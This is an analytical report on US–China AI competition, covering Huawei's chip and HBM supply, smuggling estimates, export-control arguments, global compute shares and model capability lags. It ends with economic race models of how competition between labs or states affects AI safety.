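Chinese HBM is enough for only 16 per cent of the year's chips. Huawei copes with the shortage by giving half of its chips slower memory and using them to process prompts, a stage of inference that needs less bandwidth than generating the answer. It also draws on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

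If Huawei had only Chinese HBM and no substitutes, Nvidia's advantage in 2026 would be nearly 200-fold instead of 25-fold. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to a forecast 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in HBM supply to shrink to 11-fold by then, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte should grow to ninefold as it brings out better chips. Huawei would then be making about a million H100e a year from Chinese HBM, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

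Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply to it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's optimistic estimate for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100e a year, which is less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2026. These forecasts depend on factories that China has not yet built, and on Huawei continuing to get most of CXMT's HBM while other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

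### What larger systems can recover

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s in the last quarter of 2026. At half an H100 each, the chips would together provide about 4,100 H100e, nearly 15 times as much as a rack of average 2026 Nvidia chips.

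Large systems suit "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. Engineers can spread these parts over thousands of chips, so each chip stores and processes less of the model, but the chips then have to exchange many more messages. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's system has three levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups. Messages between distant chips share connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system.

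Linked systems therefore help Huawei get more out of each chip without giving China more chips. Each large system takes thousands of chips from the same annual supply of 1.5 million, uses more electricity and has more parts that can fail.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has been a large source of compute for China. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute at the time. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that entered China, not those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

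Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, both using simulations that repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain numbers. The first method added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that journalists and the authorities detect about a quarter of smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for companies that smuggle chips for their own use. This gave 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the two results, giving more weight to the first.

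Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The detection rate is also partly a guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Analysts at ChinaTalk reached a fairly similar total of 452,000 H100e. But both estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

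Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them to China.

### Whether the controls preserve a lead or speed up self-reliance

Supporters of the controls can point out that Huawei is short of the advanced machines, HBM and access to TSMC that the United States restricts. If Chinese companies could buy a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would receive 2.3 million H100e, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import. This is evidence that the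 controls leak, but also that Chinese companies strongly want the restricted chips.

Critics of the controls worry more about the long term. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). On this view, a ban gives Huawei customers it could not have won on its own. Huawei's output is nearly doubling in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. The company is filling a large AI data centre at Horinger with its own chips, and Chinese developers increasingly use domestic hardware. James thinks it is already too late for Nvidia to win back the Chinese market.

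The controls probably help Huawei most with software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because the best AI companies use them heavily and report problems. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, since a shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a reason to make Ascend chips work. Chinese companies often publish their models, which would make it easier to share improvements. This process is at an early stage, and Huawei's software remains years behind Nvidia's.

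The H20 and the H200 partly test the argument that American sales keep China dependent. Washington allowed both chips and Beijing restricted both, so relaxing the controls did not stop China's push for self-reliance. A critic of the controls can answer that relaxing them in 2025 came too late, since no Chinese government would trust an American supplier after three years of changing rules. The critic may well be right, but if so, the case for relaxing the controls now is weaker, because China would buy American chips only until it could replace them.

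The argument about dependence also applies only to finished chips. A Chinese company that buys H200s has less need for Huawei's chips, but HBM and lithography machines would help Huawei make more and better chips. Someone who wants Nvidia to sell to China can therefore support strict limits on both without contradiction.

The commercial cost to Nvidia is uncertain. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, but Nvidia expects orders from other customers to make up the loss. Refusing Chinese customers costs Nvidia little as long as it can sell every chip it makes, but it would cost more if demand elsewhere fell.

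Analysts quoted in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times expect tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing, but they also expect demand for affordable AI services to speed the move to domestic chips (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The controls make it hard to obtain enough powerful chips for frontier training, but everyday services can run on weaker ones. As a result, the controls can slow China's progress at the frontier while strengthening its chip industry. That outcome is better for Americans who expect a race to AGI this decade than for those who want a share of the world market over several decades.

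### Exposure to a supply shock in Taiwan

The American lead in chips depends on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Nvidia and its American competitors all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a blockade, a war or a major earthquake could interrupt supplies to all of them. At Nvidia's 2026 rate, each month of lost production would reduce supply by about 1.9 million H100 equivalents, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year.

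Huawei has become less exposed to such a shock. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors made by TSMC, but the Ascend 950 relies mainly on SMIC. Without supplies from Taiwan, Huawei could still make the roughly one million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026, equivalent to a little over half a million H100e. The American advantage in new chips could then largely disappear, although chips already installed in the United States would keep working. China would also be vulnerable, because SMIC cannot yet replace its foreign lithography machines with Chinese ones. But by cutting China off from TSMC's best chips, the controls may have given Beijing one less reason to avoid a conflict that would stop their production.

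## Who holds the world's AI compute and how far apart the models are

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Estimates vary with the method, from 5 to 15 per cent for China's share of the world's AI compute and from three to ten months for its models' lag. Europe has around 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and none of the leading models.

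### Location, ownership and use

A chip can sit in a Malaysian data centre, belong to an American cloud company and run models for a Chinese customer. Each country's share of AI compute therefore depends on whether researchers count chips by location, owner or user.

The figures of 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China show where AI compute is located. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI compute has ended up since 2022, and included the chips that China makes itself. But trade records are incomplete. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports.

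China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides chip makers' sales among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, less than any of the top American hyperscalers. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total.

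An older figure of 15 per cent for China's share comes from Epoch AI's list of individual GPU clusters, which covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public. But many American clusters are missing too, so China's true share could be higher or lower than 15 per cent.

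| What the researchers counted | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips, from customs and production data | 72% | About 10% | 2022 to October 2026 |
| Ownership, in H100e | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Ownership, in gigawatts | Not given | 11.5% | 2026 |
| Location of known clusters | About 75% | 15% | May 2025 |

Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between the 5 and 10 per cent figures. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Chinese companies legally owned a little over 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises their share to about 8.5 per cent. The low and high ends of that estimate would put the share between 7 and 13 per cent.

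China's share of AI compute looks twice as large when analysts measure it in gigawatts, because Chinese chips are less efficient. That measure is useful for planning an electricity grid, but it exaggerates how much AI work the chips can do.

The chips are not always used by their owners or by companies in the country where they are located. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 but owned almost none of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and none of the counts above includes that capacity in China's total. Such rentals were generally legal until the American rule of November 2026, so Chinese developers have probably had more compute than even the 10 per cent figure suggests.

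A country's companies may work in the AI supply chain, or the work may take place on its territory, but neither is enough to give its government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares these two kinds of link. Swiss companies held nine positions in the supply chain, while Switzerland itself hosted one. Vietnam had the reverse pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory.

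### Europe's share and China's official total

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the best current estimate of Europe's share of global AI compute, roughly 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. The forecast is part of a scenario about Europe's future and draws on a database of AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. Its estimate includes Norway and Britain as well as the EU, so the EU's own share must be lower.

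Europe's share of the world's AI compute may be below 5 per cent. Europe 2031 projects that the continent will have about 2 GW by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 GW at the start of the year, and capacity was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, Europe would end 2026 with about 3 per cent. Including general-purpose cloud sites that are missing from the database could raise the figure slightly.

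Europe therefore has about as much compute on its territory as Chinese companies legally own. But American companies run much of Europe's capacity, so counting by ownership would put European companies well below Chinese ones.

China's official total was 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026. That is about 6 per cent of the world's stock if the stock has tripled annually since the end of 2025, as Epoch AI expected. This share agrees well with the ownership count, but some of the agreement may be coincidence.

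The two counts treat some chips differently. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. Relative to an H100, such a chip therefore counts for about twice as much in China's 16-bit statistics as in Epoch AI's. China's statistics also include old equipment, while Epoch AI counts only leading AI chips sold in recent years. A company that runs smuggled Nvidia chips also has a reason to leave them out of the figures it reports.

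### How many months separate the models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the gap. It compares the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with publicly available closed models. The first closed model to match Kimi's score on a general index of AI ability was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which did so 93 days before 3 December 2026.

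The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown since then because no Chinese developer has released a better model, and it will keep growing until one does. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the closed ones, which Epoch AI converts to a lag of four months. Eight points is also the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. A gap measured in months therefore depends partly on when the leading companies released their models.

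Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the longest tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The best closed models completed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models did. Since this length doubles every five and a half months for closed models, the open ones were about 4.4 months behind.

The delay is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a version of the ECI limited to hacking skills, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a somewhat shorter delay with slightly older models. That delay had fallen from between six and ten months through most of 2025.

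| Test | Delay of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index used by Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months |
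| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

All these delays are for open-weight models rather than Chinese models specifically, but the two groups largely overlap. Four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese in August 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Chinese companies also don't seem to be keeping much better models closed. In April 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 on the ECI, slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, which scored 152.

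Unreleased models make all these figures uncertain. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score with private models before they released anything. If American companies kept their models private for three months longer than Moonshot did, a three-month gap would actually be six months. Raschka also dates an open model from the day its weights became public, which overstates the delay when a developer offers the model online first, but this error is smaller.

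### European developers

European developers are harder to rank because researchers mostly measure the leaders. In December 2026, the best closed model was American and the best open-weight model was Chinese. The best-known European developer is Mistral, in Paris, which Epoch AI lists as a user of a 1 GW campus planned in France for 2028. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and, unlike leading Chinese developers, published everything, including the training data.

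A shortage of chips does not fully explain Europe's position. Europe seems to be shorter of companies with the staff and money to prepare a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 septillion operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 on the ECI. JUPITER, the German supercomputer with about 24,000 H100e, could perform that many in about nine days if its chips ran at a third of their rated 16-bit speed. A European company could not catch up simply by booking JUPITER, because Moonshot also needed compute for experiments and JUPITER has many other users, but access to one such machine would have been enough for the final run.

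Several European companies, including Siemens, have tried Chinese open-weight models in their own systems, BOFIT reports. Companies can run these models on European computers without the developer's continued permission, which gives them some of the independence that the EU wants to gain through its gigafactories.

### Why a sevenfold gap in compute is not a larger gap in models

In a passage quoted by 4o4 AI, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead given the difference in compute. The surprise comes partly from comparing a ratio of compute with a lead measured in time. A proper comparison requires estimating how many months of progress a sevenfold difference in compute is worth.

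Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 a year. At that pace, compute grows sevenfold in about 15 months, so a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about that far behind if compute were the only source of progress.

But methods also improve, and many spread. The shared techniques that Mertens and colleagues measured had the same effect as increasing compute about 2.3-fold each year. A Chinese developer that learns these techniques as soon as its rivals do is held back only by having less compute. The combined effect of compute and shared methods grows about tenfold a year, so a sevenfold compute disadvantage would put that developer about ten months behind.

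Ten months is close to the delay on private benchmarks, so those results need little further explanation. The general indexes are harder to explain because they show a delay of only three or four months. By the same arithmetic, a delay that short would correspond to about half the American compute rather than a seventh.

#### Benchmark choice

The tests account for much of this. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by about twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, as on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions have leaked into their training data. The private tests may also cover skills in which closed models are stronger, but Lambert also finds closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

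Old tests can also make models look closer in ability than they are, because weaker models can still raise their scores after the best ones answer nearly every question. SemiAnalysis therefore used different benchmarks for each period and set the best score in each to 100. By that measure, DeepSeek's V3 had almost matched GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

#### Compute for customers

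National totals also include much compute that isn't used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use many chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, and Google rents out many more.

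The leading laboratories also spend heavily on answering users. OpenAI reportedly spends $3.9 billion a year answering non-paying users, about a quarter of the $16 billion it spent on cloud computing in 2025. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's summary of an Epoch AI study of Chinese companies' revenue, reports that DeepSeek, which has far fewer users, puts more than 70 per cent of its compute into training. The gap in training compute is therefore probably smaller than the gap in total compute between the United States and China.

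It has not disappeared, though. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models still show American training runs many times larger than Chinese ones:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute, septillion operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
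| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the training compute. Based on the arithmetic above, the expected delay would be about a year. Both large American figures are speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, and the margin of error on each score is larger than two points.

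#### Efficiency and distillation

Chinese developers may use their compute better, since scarcity gives them a reason to. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored five points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with almost the same compute, but the scores have overlapping margins of error, and OpenAI did not design gpt-oss as its best model. A very large training run can also use chips poorly. xAI apparently used about a hundred times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B, and Grok 4 scored less than two points higher.

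Another possible explanation is that followers copy the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheaper than discovering the same abilities through their own experiments. Distillation would help explain why followers stay close to the leaders but rarely pass them, and why their models do better on familiar tests than on new ones.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes, because the companies do not publish their full training data. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. That was enough time to use Fable's answers in some late training, but hardly enough to build a whole model on them. Moonshot could have used earlier American models for longer. Chinese developers also do plenty of their own research. MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, spend most of their research compute on work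 other than the final training run, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy everything important.

Shared methods and the choice of tests seem to explain most of why a sevenfold gap in compute has led to a gap of only months between models. Using compute to serve customers also matters, though no one has measured by how much. The evidence that distillation is the main cause is still mostly circumstantial. Compute may become more important again. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), expects closed laboratories to gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which requires many users and the chips to serve them.

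### Revenue and adoption

American companies are much further ahead in revenue than in model quality. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) estimates annual recurring revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Among Chinese companies, it puts ByteDance first at about $4 billion, followed by Alibaba at $2.4 billion and Z.ai at $1.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to their models, so they leave out what AI adds to their advertising and other businesses.

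The Chinese companies have many users. ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million a month, Alibaba's Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million. About 6 per cent of those who used MiniMax's apps in 2025 paid, compared with about 5 per cent for ChatGPT, so Chinese users are not unusually reluctant to pay. But the prices are lower. A basic subscription to MiniMax's video generator costs about 55 yuan ($8) a month, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

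Open weights reduce revenue further, because anyone with enough chips can sell the same model. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and at first handled 88 per cent of the model's traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace. Twenty days later 26 other companies were selling it, eight of them more cheaply, and Z.ai's share had fallen to 22 per cent. DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how widely people use Chinese AI.

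The ranking reverses when models are ordered by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the five most-used models there were all Chinese at one point in mid-July 2026. But OpenRouter suits developers who switch easily between models and look for low prices. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate China's share of worldwide use.

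If winning the race means market share, the assessment of these figures depends on whether share is measured by revenue or by use. American companies earn most of the revenue, while Chinese models spread partly because their developers charge so little. A government that wants influence over technical standards might prefer wide use to high revenue, but a company needs revenue to pay for its next training run.

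Low revenue also makes it harder for Chinese developers to buy more compute. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that all Chinese AI investment will total $139 billion in 2026. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, more than a third of that amount. Rhodium estimates that China's buildout is 15 to 20 per cent of the size of the American one.

Investors are betting that Chinese AI companies' revenue will grow. They value Moonshot at about 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Z.ai's roughly twentyfold revenue growth between January and August 2026 gives them some encouragement. But its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was only about 26 per cent in the first half of the year, compared with an estimated 65 per cent at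 Anthropic.

The Chinese state makes up some of the difference. State funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to Rhodium figures reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). In chips and servers, state-backed investors provided 47 per cent and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14 per cent. China's chip industry can therefore keep expanding for some time without the profits that American companies need to satisfy lenders and shareholders.

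## What race models and an experiment say about safety

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, a team that is far ahead can be more careful than one with a rival close behind. If so, the American lead in compute could benefit safety as well as business. Later models describe conditions in which a lead makes a race more dangerous, and economists have modelled the possible effects of a shared limit on the speed of development. Two researchers have also tested how people behave in a simplified race. The numbers in the models are assumptions and the players are often companies, so the results do not apply directly to the American and Chinese governments.

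### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

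Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's ability. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

1. To overtake, the follower must make up the leader's advantage in ability by skipping precautions. Its safety level has to be lower than the leader's by more than the lead.
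2. If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of just under (leader's safety − lead), which is also the value of overtaking.
3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − enmity) × leader's safety.
4. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants to win and to avoid a disaster, so it chooses the highest level that keeps the follower back.

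The leader's safety level is therefore the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reached it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
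| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 56% |

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.7, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning this way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while losing would be worth only 0.28.

In the formula, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. Supporters of chip export controls can use this to argue that a United States further ahead of China could take more care, and supporters of diplomacy can use it to argue for reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But the two approaches can conflict. In the last row of the table, the lead is a third larger than in the first row, but the enmity is 50% greater and the leader is less safe. Export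 controls might have this effect if they antagonise China more than they delay it. Nobody has measured either quantity on the model's scale.

Another problem with using the formula to defend export controls is that, with more than two teams, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. The nearest rival of a leading American AI company is usually another American company, since the best Chinese models are months behind. Keeping chips from China does not widen that lead. By the same derivation, a more distant Chinese rival would matter most only if its enmity were greater in proportion to the distance.

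A lead also lets a developer be cautious, but doesn't ensure that it will be. The leader in the model fears disaster and uses its whole advantage for safety. A company that doubts the danger could instead use the same advantage to gain market share.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose that enmity is 1 and that abilities vary over a range twice as wide as the cost of complete safety. Their formulas then give the following chances of disaster:

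| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, whereas a team that knows nothing about the teams' abilities cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Real AI companies fall between the last two rows, because public tests reveal the abilities of released models but not of unreleased ones.

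In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck and made the players two states developing a dangerous military technology. The "decisiveness" of the race determines how much a higher score improves a state's chances. With a decisiveness of 5, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62 per cent of the time. With 10 it wins 73 per cent of the time, and with 50 it almost always wins.

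More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy helps. In one set of simulations with high enmity, open knowledge of competitors' abilities was safer when decisiveness was below about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. When progress depends heavily on luck, a close rival is less of a reason to cut safety, and a state that can see it is far behind may stop trying to catch up.

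Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Altman's warning in 2017 about a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project could have had a similar effect if American officials had acted on it.

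Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. That is too optimistic for AI, since companies on both sides release their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption and found that both states then take fewer precautions, because a state's own precautions protect it less when its rival's mistakes can also cause a disaster.

A moderate lead may be worse than none. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states that learn over time and can use a technology before they understand its dangers, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. A follower that is far behind tends to give up, and one that is only moderately hostile tends to wait. But a more hostile follower that is fairly close will gamble on an unsafe version, and the danger falls if it catches up. China could fit that description if it is months behind in models, short of chips and convinced that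 the United States wants to keep it behind. If so, extending the American lead by a few months would not necessarily make anyone safer.

In the same model, making a technology safer through research can encourage states to use a more powerful version that they would otherwise have considered too risky. Below a certain level of safety, the added risk can outweigh the improvement.

### A speed limit for companies

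The economist Li Gan (2026) modelled the speed of the whole industry, rather than the safety of the winner, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company, or lab, chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

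| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three adopts the common rule's share alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | Not given | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
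| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the research share that would be best for the three labs together. This share is so small that capability research almost stops. The labs still finish after 69 months because their compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

Gan measures how much cumulative hazard another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Cumulative hazard is the danger added up over the whole period, and it comes to 1.39 when the three labs race. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.0025 of hazard. A racing lab requires 0.083, which is 33 times as much. About 0.0025 of that reflects the ordinary loss from waiting. Another 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the chance of beating its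 rivals to the prize.

This also explains why one lab's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of what the common rule does. The lab gives up its chance of the prize, and its rivals slow down only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about a similar race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that in their model a firm that convincingly commits to safety leads its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, when one lab takes slightly more care, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what the companies are worth without it, and speed up if it is small.

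Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. In the model, audits without a speed limit do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster, but they could make it safer. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But the labs would also raise capability research to 75 per cent of their compute, which cancels part of the benefit. Combining the same safety share with a common speed rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent.

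Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted how strongly the prize attracts labs until three labs in the model chose that speed. The model therefore calculates what a common rule would change if companies raced this fast, but it is not evidence that they will. If the assumed risk is 25 per cent, the rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

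Some people would reject even the lower figure. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the risk from AI are 5 to 10 per cent, though not specifically for development at full speed. If the true figure at full speed is below about 12 per cent, Gan's explanation for the racing fails, because labs would go faster than assumed even with no prize to win. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. Without that progress, neither racing labs nor labs following the common rule would slow down.

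A result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may be the most relevant to governments that support data centres. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but raises it when there are many. Beyond a certain number, firms continue to race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Cheap land, faster permits and guaranteed purchases could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many developers benefit.

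A government could also enter the race itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a public project that puts safety before speed can make private competitors more cautious. The United States, China and the EU instead use most of their public programmes to help companies build or rent computers, without asking them to slow down.

### Restraint between countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models two countries instead of labs. It assumes that the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. In the model, the follower therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, so the leader can pause for that long without falling behind.

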